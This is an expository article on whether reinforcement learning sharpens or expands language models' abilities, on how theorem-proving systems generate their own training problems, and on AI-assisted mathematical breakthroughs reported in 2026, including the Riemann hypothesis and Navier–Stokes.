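Other experiments find gains that persist even when models get many attempts. Oh and colleagues cite *ProRL*, which argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. They also cite *RL Grokking Recipe*, which makes a similar case for grokking, a sudden jump in performance after a long period of little visible progress.

Several of these studies test whether a model that knows two skills separately can learn to combine them. Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions such as $f$ and $g$ but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning then helped the models learn the combination and apply what they had learned in new settings. If $f$ doubles a number and $g$ adds three, for example, then to find $f(g(5))$ a model must know both functions and also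 apply them in the right order, adding three to get 8 and then doubling that to get 16.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies to test whether a 1.5-billion-parameter model could combine facts it had memorised with facts in the prompt. For instance, the prompt might name a newspaper's new editor, and the model would have to recall the name and job of that editor's business partner. After fine-tuning directly on combined questions, the model reached 90% accuracy on familiar kinds of question but only 18% on those involving a relation that no training question had asked about, such as "advisor".

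The team got better results by fine-tuning on the two skills separately and then using reinforcement learning on combined questions. The RL-trained model stayed well ahead of the fine-tuned one even at 512 attempts. But when fine-tuning had already covered the combined questions, the two models' scores met by about 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore seemed to expand what the model could do when fine-tuning had covered only the separate skills, and to sharpen existing abilities when it had already covered the combined questions.

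In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts, the trained models solved about 70% of puzzles with five numbers and over 40% of those with six. The researchers also removed every training puzzle of the form A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely did for the puzzles that needed them. After reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles, the model used them successfully.

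The models combined some skills more easily than others. Expressions that split evenly into two parts were the easiest. Those that required planning ahead, such as A/(B − C/D), were harder because the models had to commit to the division before working out what to divide by.

Reinforcement learning also seems to have expanded what a search agent could do. In *KARL* (2026), Databricks AI Research trained agents to answer questions by searching large collections of documents. After three rounds of training on biomedical reports, the better of the agent's two attempts scored higher on average than the best of the starting model's 16. In a separate experiment with questions about web documents, the starting model failed some questions in all 16 attempts. An agent trained only on other questions solved 37.2% of these at least once.

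Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a question was beyond the starting model, though. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail all 16 about 44% of the time. With 128 or 1,000 attempts, the starting model might have caught up, as the base models did in the mathematics experiments by Yue and colleagues.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) suggest in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that the usual fine-tuning stage causes the sharpening. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model, saved copies along the way, and applied reinforcement learning directly to those copies. On grade-school mathematics, this raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning on the same questions raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They attribute this to the model having less to discover by exploring once it has seen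 the solutions.

This can't be the whole explanation. In their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, and the curves still crossed. Some crossed only after tens or hundreds of attempts, whereas Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32. The models Bansal and colleagues used were also much smaller and had been trained on far less text, so they probably had more left to learn.

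Direct reinforcement learning (RL) worked less well on competition mathematics. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining considerably increased the gain from RL, but making the model four times larger did not. This fits the view that RL depends on what the model learned in pretraining, even when RL raises coverage.

### What the base model already knows

Qu argues that these conflicting results arise because the models started with different abilities, and distinguishes three cases. If the base model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them common. If it has every necessary skill but almost never combines them correctly, the difficulty is finding a first success to reward. If it lacks one of the skills, it probably needs to be taught that skill before reinforcement learning can help.

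Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applied in that order to 48213, they give 82134 and then 12134. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. Qu prepared three small models in different ways and then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows results on new problems.

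| Model and preparation | pass@1, before and after RL | pass@64, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, one operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3, both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma 3, both operations separately | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3, both operations and 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3, both operations and 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

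The Qwen3 model in the second row performed each individual operation perfectly, but learned nothing from reinforcement learning because it never produced a complete solution. Gemma 3 had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which Qu discovered by looking through its records. Those few successes were enough to get training started. Anyone who looked only at the test problems would have thought that Gemma 3 started from the same position as Qwen3, and concluded that reinforcement learning had created an ability from nothing.

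The distinction between having complete solutions and having the separate skills is useful, but so far the evidence supports only having complete solutions as a predictor. After 300 combined examples, models that had never practised the second operation by itself still failed almost every separate test of it. Reinforcement learning nevertheless raised their single-attempt success on the combined problems from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the measure of separate skills hasn't yet been shown to add predictive power. The experiment is also very small, with models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and two simple operations, and real problems rarely break down into such clear parts.

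Developers can supply the first success by other means. In competition mathematics, Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems at or just beyond a model's reach. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then used reinforcement learning. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This shows that little teaching may be needed, but since the gain came from teaching and reinforcement learning together, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can expand coverage.

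### Impossible or very unlikely?

Everyone in this debate has to infer what a model can't do from a limited number of failures. If a model fails $n$ times in a row, its true chance of success could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit is 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.3% after 1,024, and it never reaches zero. In principle, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce every correct answer, as would random typing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and their claim is about numbers of attempts that are feasible in practice.

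If a model's abilities are defined by what it can solve in a practical number of attempts, the same training process can count as both sharpening and expansion. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in two. This is sharpening, because training has only made an existing answer more likely. But in a test with 1,000 attempts, the problem would almost certainly go from unsolved to easy, which a study could report as expansion.

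This question has practical consequences for long tasks. Suppose a task succeeds only if every step does, and each step has the same independent chance of success.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about $10^{-46}$ |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would almost certainly never complete the 1,000-step task. Even if it had made a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang, its chance of succeeding even once would be below one in a billion billion. At 99.9% reliability per step, it completes the task more than a third of the time. For practical purposes, the ability to do the whole task is new, even though the model has only become more reliable at steps the base model could already do nine times out of ten.

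The table also suggests how training could teach a model a long task that never produces a reward at first. A model with 90% reliability per step completes ten-step tasks about a third of the time, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to learn from. Once practice raises its reliability to 99%, it can learn from 100-step tasks, and at 99.9% it can learn from 1,000-step tasks.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea with four systems of symbolic calculation that they invented, one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They used reinforcement learning to train models only on single operations, then tested them on calculations of two to five steps. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight. The average success rate on the newly solvable problems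 was about 60%.

The base model could probably already solve some of those problems, but only rarely. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time has a 0.24% chance of completing five steps, and would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time. If training raises that rate to 70% per step, the chance of completing all five rises to 17%. Wang and colleagues propose this mechanism, and success on whole problems did largely follow the product of the success rates on the separate steps. Training also made some models worse at operations they had mastered, because the objective rewards average performance, which can improve even when individual skills decline.

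Real tasks can be harder or easier than this calculation assumes. If even one step requires something the model can't do, making the other 999 more reliable won't help. A research project may depend on one such step, for example an idea that the model would practically never have. But a model can often notice a mistake and fix it. If it corrects nine in ten of its errors, a reliability of 99% per step becomes 99.9%. The argument is therefore strongest for long work made of familiar steps, such as building a large piece of software, and weakest where success depends on a single unlikely insight.

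### Whose limit is it?

Even if reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base model, the trained model could still surpass the best humans. The base model's coverage includes everything it might produce in a very large number of attempts, and people may not have thought of all of it. Suppose a base model finds a valid proof of an unsolved conjecture once in 100,000 attempts. That proof is within the base model's coverage, even though no mathematician has found one. A proof checker can identify it, since checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and reinforcement learning on similar problems could help the model find such proofs more often.

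Oh and colleagues give a related reason to preserve coverage. They suggest that open scientific questions and the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics may be solved by an unusual attempt that works once rather than by a routine that works every time. If so, sharpening is a drawback at the limits of human knowledge, because it can remove the rare answers that would have been most valuable.

The experiments on sharpening provide little evidence about how close models are to the best humans. They mostly used school and competition mathematics, programming exercises, online shopping or invented puzzles, and people could already do nearly all of these tasks. They measured how much a trained model differed from its base model, but didn't compare either with the best people. Strong evidence for either sharpening or expansion is therefore compatible with a model that is far better or far worse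 than the best people.

The limit also applies to one base model at a time. If a developer trains a second model on the first one's best checked answers, solutions that were rare in the first may be common in the second before its own reinforcement learning begins. The distillation result from Yue and colleagues suggests that coverage can grow this way.

### Small experiments and large models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards and from short training runs. The largest model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and the largest in the study of agents had 35 billion. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps, Qu for 150, and Oh and colleagues for 200 in the experiments that isolated reinforcement learning. Brief training may mostly refine what the base model can already do, because there is little time for anything else.

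Little has been published about the effects of reinforcement learning at the scale of the leading companies' models. Bansal and colleagues call testing their findings at that scale "essential future work". Oh and colleagues also leave open whether heavier reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert. Lambert theorizes that the base model determines most of a finished model's potential and that later training brings it out, but he cautions that this may describe lighter training better than the compute-heavy reinforcement learning used on the leading models.

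Reinforcement learning might help larger models either more or less than smaller ones. In the agent experiments, larger base models needed fewer attempts to overtake their finished versions, so a large model may lose more from sharpening. But a larger base model solves more problems at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on. A developer could test this by saving copies of a large model throughout reinforcement learning and giving each one thousands of attempts at hard problems with reliable checks. The problems would need to include long tasks, where small gains in reliability matter most.

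## How do mathematics systems train on problems no person wrote?

Computers can check mathematical proofs more reliably than work in almost any other field. When a theorem and its proof are written in a formal language, a computer can check every step, and it will accept a correct proof even if no person has read it or could have found it. A system can therefore practise on millions of problems without human graders, but people have written far too few problems in a form that a computer can check.

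### Proof as a one-player game

Most of this work uses the formal language Lean. Lean displays what is known so far and what remains to be proved, and the user applies a tactic, which is a short command that changes this state. In a proof that for every whole number $n$ there is a prime larger than $n$, a good first tactic defines $p$ as the smallest prime factor of $n! + 1$, where $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. Every whole number from 2 to $n$ divides $n!$ exactly, so dividing $n! + 1$ by it leaves a remainder of 1. Since $p$ divides $n! + 1$ exactly, it must be larger than $n$. Once nothing remains to be proved, a part of Lean called the kernel checks the whole argument.

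Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, compare formal theorem proving to a one-player game, with proof states as positions and tactics as moves. They note that it differs from board games in its starting positions. A Go program can practice indefinitely by playing itself from the same empty board, but each theorem is a separate starting position, so a mathematics system needs a supply of theorems to train on.

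### Theorems from random diagrams

AlphaGeometry, a 2024 Google DeepMind system, gets its theorems from random diagrams. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it makes a theorem and its proof at the same time. The system handles only plane geometry and uses a specialised language instead of Lean.

Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC, the midpoint D of BC, and several other points. A deduction engine applies the rules of geometry and algebra until it can derive nothing new. It derives, for example, that the angles at B and C are equal, because triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths. The program then traces this conclusion back to the facts it depends on and discards the rest of the diagram. The proof uses D, but D isn't part of the theorem ("if AB equals AC, the angles at B and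 C are equal"), so the program moves D into the proof as a point that the solver has to add.

Adding points is the hard part of olympiad geometry. The engine can work out what follows from the points in a diagram, but there is no limit to the points someone could add. The program that generates AlphaGeometry's training data avoids this search because its diagrams include the useful point from the start. As with Yudkowsky's list of factored numbers, the resulting text is harder to predict than to write. A network trained to predict it can learn to find constructions that the program didn't have to search for.

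The team ran this process on 100,000 processors for 72 hours. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which included an added construction. They trained a network with 151 million parameters on this text alone, using ordinary next-word prediction. To solve a problem, the network proposes a construction and the engine derives what follows. They repeat this until the engine reaches the theorem or the search hits its limit.

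Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. None of the 30 was in the training data.

| Source of added constructions | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None (deduction engine alone) | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules of thumb written by people | 18 |
| Network trained on synthetic proofs | 25 |

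All four rows use the same engine, so they give a fairly direct comparison of human and synthetic sources for one skill. GPT-4 added only one problem to the engine's total, although it had learned from a large amount of human mathematics and the small network had learned from none. The full system came close to the average gold medallist on these problems. However, people had written its deduction rules and its list of possible constructions, and a quarter of the olympiad's geometry problems couldn't be expressed in its language.

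### AlphaProof

AlphaGeometry's method needs an engine that can quickly derive everything that follows from a random starting point, and building one for another branch of mathematics takes deep expertise. AlphaProof (Hubert et al.) covers much more of mathematics but starts from problems people wrote.

Its 3-billion-parameter network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written mathematics. Reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so the team trained a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, a task called autoformalisation. The model translated each of about 1 million problems in many ways, producing about 80 million Lean statements.

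Many of the translations were wrong. With one attempt at each of 50 representative olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right. But a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement to practise on. If a problem is about positive integers and the translation leaves out "positive", the new statement may be false because it fails for zero, and disproving it is a small exercise. AlphaProof therefore tried to disprove statements as well as prove them.

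In each attempt, the network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, while a tree search adapted from AlphaZero explores the possibilities. Each tactic carries a one-point penalty, which favours short proofs. Lean checks the result, and the network learns from the successful proofs and disproofs. A scheduler prioritises new problems and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for AI), or 4,000 chips running for 20 days. The translation work took another 100,000 TPU-days.

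When search alone fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof can train on that problem. Gemini writes variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalisations and facts that might help in a proof. Simple programs add more by changing the problem's assumptions or goal. A copy of AlphaProof then practises on the original and hundreds of thousands of variants. The table shows the share of problems solved from past olympiads (without geometry) and from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

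| Average computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The table shows that a system can write its own easier problems leading up to a hard one. It doesn't show that variants work better than an equal amount of extra search, because 50 TPU-days is 100 times as much computation as 12 TPU-hours.

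At the 2024 olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidates and AlphaProof tried to refute the wrong ones, eliminating 99% of them on the first problem but only 7% on the sixth. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A successor to AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score that was one point short of gold and clearly behind the best contestants. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, whereas contestants get four and a half hours for three problems.

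### Full marks in ordinary language

A year later, general language models did better without Lean. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 olympiad, a gold-medal result. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contestants' time limit.

The companies disclosed little about how they had trained these models. Google DeepMind said it had used new reinforcement learning techniques with data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and had given its model a selection of good solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. That isn't enough to work out how much of the skill came from human solutions and how much from practice.

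In July 2026 a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, became the first AI to get full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Chen reports. Huawei's model also scored 100%, according to the Bahraini newspaper *Al-Bilad*. Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026) presents the result as AI catching up with humans. That is about right, because a few contestants also get full marks in most years. The olympiad can't show whether a model is better than these contestants, because the maximum score is 42. The contestants are also school students, who are rarely the world's best mathematicians.

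### Systems that set their own problems

A fixed set of problems, however large, eventually stops being useful for training, because the model has mastered some and nearly always fails the rest. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) reports that at one point in training, a model had made 2.5 million attempts at the theorems it had not yet proved, and only 131 were correct.

The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) uses one language model in two roles, conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer reads a theorem with its proof and proposes a related statement. The prover makes 32 attempts to prove each statement, and Lean checks them. The conjecturer then trains on the statements that the prover proved in at least one but no more than a quarter of its attempts. As the prover improves, statements that used to qualify become too easy, so the conjecturer has to propose harder ones.

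One of the starting theorems was that $1 + x^2 \le (1+x)^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. The model conjectured from this that $1 + x^n \le (1+x)^{2n}$ for every positive integer $n$. The new statement is harder, but a similar method proves it.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to short Python programs. The model might write a program that sorts a list and returns the second number, along with the input [5, 2, 9]. Running the program gives the correct output, 5. The model can then practise predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that gives a certain output, or reconstructing the program from examples. As the proposer, the model gets a reward of 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails.

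| Solver's success rate | Proposer's reward in *Absolute Zero* | Can STP's conjecturer train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 in 32 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 1 in 4 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | No |
| Always | 0 | No |

Both systems improved considerably. STP proved 28.5% of a collection of about 89,000 statements, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system. The earlier system used a different model, so the method may not explain the whole difference. In a separate experiment with Isabelle, another proof checker, the team stopped conjecturing partway through and continued with ordinary training on the existing statements. The system then improved more slowly, which is better evidence that the conjectures helped. 28.5% is closer to the maximum than it looks, because many of the statements are false. When Dong and Ma examined 20 statements that STP hadn't proved, they judged only seven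 to be provable.

In *Absolute Zero*, practising on self-written programs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests from 27.5% to 38.4%. A version specialised in code rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. These gains are surprisingly large for training that included no mathematics problems. But similar models trained on human mathematics problems scored between 38.5% and 45.8%, so the self-written problems were not better than human ones for this purpose. The gains also depended on the starting model. Llama 3.1 rose only from 3.4% to 6.8%. Zhao and colleagues gave each model one attempt per problem, so some of the improvement may be sharpening, in which a model learns to give more reliably the answers it could already sometimes find.

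### When harder problems aren't better problems

A reward for difficulty can encourage pointless problems. Suppose a prover succeeds on an easy statement 80% of the time. If the conjecturer joins ten unrelated statements like this into one, the prover's chance of proving them all is about 11%. The new statement would earn a reward of 0.89 under the *Absolute Zero* formula and fall within STP's range. But the prover would learn little from the combined statement that it couldn't learn from the ten parts.

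Dong and Ma tried to prevent this by discarding conjectures whose proofs were short compared with their statements. They also gave more weight to conjectures resembling the human-written statements that STP had yet to prove, so that the conjecturer would keep covering different topics. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that over long runs conjecturers still drift into artificially complicated problems. It gives the language model a third role, as a guide that scores each problem for how clean and natural it is and how relevant it is to the unsolved targets. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each problem.

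*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) represents theorems as points in a network and links two of them if every prover under consideration has nearly the same chance of proving each. A conjecturer that moves along these links could lead a prover from easy theorems to hard ones in small steps. The paper's first result assumes that the conjecturer's moves connect the theorems well enough, and nobody knows whether this is true of real mathematics. A theorem that depends on a completely new idea, for example, may not be linked to any slightly easier theorem.

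### What people still supply

These systems depend on people in different ways. The agent in the last row of the table, from *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024), had no pretraining and set itself problems it could only just solve. Dong and Ma note that it worked in a much simpler setting than Lean.

| System | Source of training problems | What the network learned from first | What else people supplied |
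|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Random diagrams | Nothing | Geometry language, constructions and deduction rules |
| AlphaProof | Translated human problems, then variants | Human text, code and proofs | Lean and Mathlib |
| STP | Translated human problems and its own conjectures | Human text, code and proofs | Lean and Mathlib |
| *Absolute Zero* | Its own programs | Human text and code | Python and one trivial program |
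| *Learning Formal Mathematics* | Its own conjectures | Nothing | Axioms and a simple formal language |

The systems in the middle three rows needed human writing to start as they did. AlphaProof kept using it during reinforcement learning, when a tenth of its training examples came from Mathlib. The guide in the self-guidance study is also a language model, and it presumably learned what looks natural mostly from mathematics that people wrote.

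Some of this human help doesn't limit what a system can achieve. The checker serves the same purpose as the rules of Go, which people also invented, and AlphaGo Zero still surpassed human players. Pretraining on human text gives a system its first successes, and the system can then improve beyond them through practice.

Definitions are a more serious restriction. AlphaProof couldn't attempt most olympiad geometry because Mathlib lacked some of the necessary concepts, such as the circle that touches all three sides of a triangle. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a public benchmark, is similarly meant for problems that people can state mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of extra set-up. Lean lets a system write its own definitions, but it can only check that a definition makes sense, and mathematicians may need years to find out whether it is useful.

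Choosing questions is also difficult. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) observes that rewarding an agent for reaching anything new works well in a maze but not in mathematics, where only some new results are interesting. A computer can produce true statements about whole numbers forever without producing an interesting one. In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025), a system that made and proved its own conjectures rediscovered a theorem from the research literature. The paper describes the statements it highlights as fairly natural to conjecture and leaves deeper ones to future work. Hubert and colleagues also call mathematical taste an open research question.

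With a famous conjecture, people have already chosen the question and usually defined the terms, so a system doesn't need taste to prove it. A system could therefore surpass every mathematician at proving theorems while still depending on mathematicians to decide what is worth proving. Founding a new branch of mathematics would be a harder test, because the system would have to invent the concepts before anyone could state the theorems.

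## Do the mathematical results of 2026 show AI surpassing the best mathematicians?

The mathematical results of 2026 show AI surpassing the best mathematicians at finding proofs. Between May and November, AI systems, and mathematicians working with them, solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Two of these were Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Open problems test whether AI can surpass the best humans more directly than an olympiad does, since a model can at best tie in an olympiad. But people chose nearly all the problems and supplied many of the ideas.

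### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function starts from the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers $s$. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every $s$ at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 18 billion trillion primes below $10^{24}$, for example, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of this number is off by at most about 2 trillion.

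On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which extends it to a larger family of functions. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge published only a four-page note and the proof itself, written in Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the code ran to 17 million lines, probably more than people have ever written in Lean. Few people expected a proof so soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

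A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Lean's main library. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have themselves been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

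No complete version of the proof exists that a person could read. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written paper would exceed 250,000 pages. Alpöge then called that figure a joke, put the length at about 60,000 pages and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. The guess proved right five days after the release, when a team at Anthropic posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. This shorter proof passed the checks that Rubinstein (2026) describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but it derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

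### The suggestion from Claude

Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of who contributed what. The proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Stepanov's method bounds the number of certain points by constructing a function that is zero at all of them, many times over. In the simplest case, a polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated $M$ times at each of $N$ points, then

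$$N \le \frac{D}{M}$$

so more repeats give a tighter bound. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

Alpöge had been combining two different ideas in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. This led to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one more repeat. Claude then suggested using about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the primes up to $X$. Alpöge considers this suggestion astonishing and says there were tens like it. Alpöge writes that by the end Claude "far outpaced me".

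The note's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result that its own AI had found, to 16 November. This is the account of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. The Lean code proves the theorem but doesn't record who had which idea.

### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

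Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ an outside force. The Millennium problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. Under the official rules, a solution can be either a proof that flows with no outside force stay smooth or an example of blow-up, which may include an outside force if that force is smooth.

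In September, OpenAI's agents proved that blow-up can happen with a smooth force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up while its total energy stays finite. The strategy came largely from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). They had built blow-ups from an infinite sequence of smooth layers, and the missing step was to keep the combined force smooth. In their examples it was too rough to qualify, because infinitely many smooth pieces can add up to something that isn't smooth, just as infinitely many smooth waves can add up to a zigzag.

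Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge had used AI to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity shortly before OpenAI's announcement. On 20 November they announced a proof that blow-up can occur without an outside force. Many mathematicians regard this unforced case as the real problem (Faisal, 2026, *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*). But their 79-page paper depends on a numerical calculation that they had not released by the following day, so other mathematicians could not yet check the whole argument.

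### How many problems has AI solved?

A few striking successes could reflect luck or careful selection, so a broader count is useful. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Mentions measure fame rather than difficulty, but fame is relevant because many good mathematicians have probably tried the famous problems. Some of the recent solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance rather than from AI alone.

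The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of them as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. The company had posed about 4,000 problems that no one had solved, and the model fully solved around 6% of them.

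One of the October results was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and the proof has a version in Lean, according to *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a guide to the release by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Mathematicians had tried for more than a century to prove any fixed limit below 1. The new limit means that the standard estimate of the number of primes below $10^{24}$ is off by at most very roughly a billion trillion, compared with 2 trillion under the full hypothesis. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that such a result had seemed "complete science fiction". The full hypothesis was settled six weeks later.

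People working without AI may still solve some of these problems. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis but says it is far from ready. If the proof is correct, AI's advantage on that problem was speed, since Masullo has worked on it for more than a decade.

### Why did AI succeed where mathematicians had failed?

AI may be combining known human ideas on a scale no person can match. If so, experts should be able to recognise the ingredients of its proofs, and they often do. The Navier–Stokes proof clearly draws on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, found a favourite trick in two of the October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". Álvaro Lozano-Robledo complained, in a remark posted by theHigherGeometer (2026), that examples found by Claude had exploited work by Noam Elkies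 and Zev Klagsbrun, and that this emerged only when someone reverse-engineered the examples.

Sauer's case adds evidence that the experiments on combining scattered knowledge lacked, because the model had to notice that the trick applied. In the experiments, the question told the model which facts to join. Combining known ideas is also much of what mathematicians do. Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A proof made entirely of known ideas could therefore still be the kind of achievement mathematicians were hoping for.

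A second possibility is that reinforcement learning has made the models better at reasoning. If so, newer models should succeed with fewer attempts, and there is some evidence that they do. The September proof took about 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result took 1 to 20 million tokens, about as much as one of those agents. OpenAI also said that a single agent had produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). However, most of the October problems were probably easier than Navier–Stokes. The companies have also published too little about training for outsiders to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of larger networks or better pretraining.

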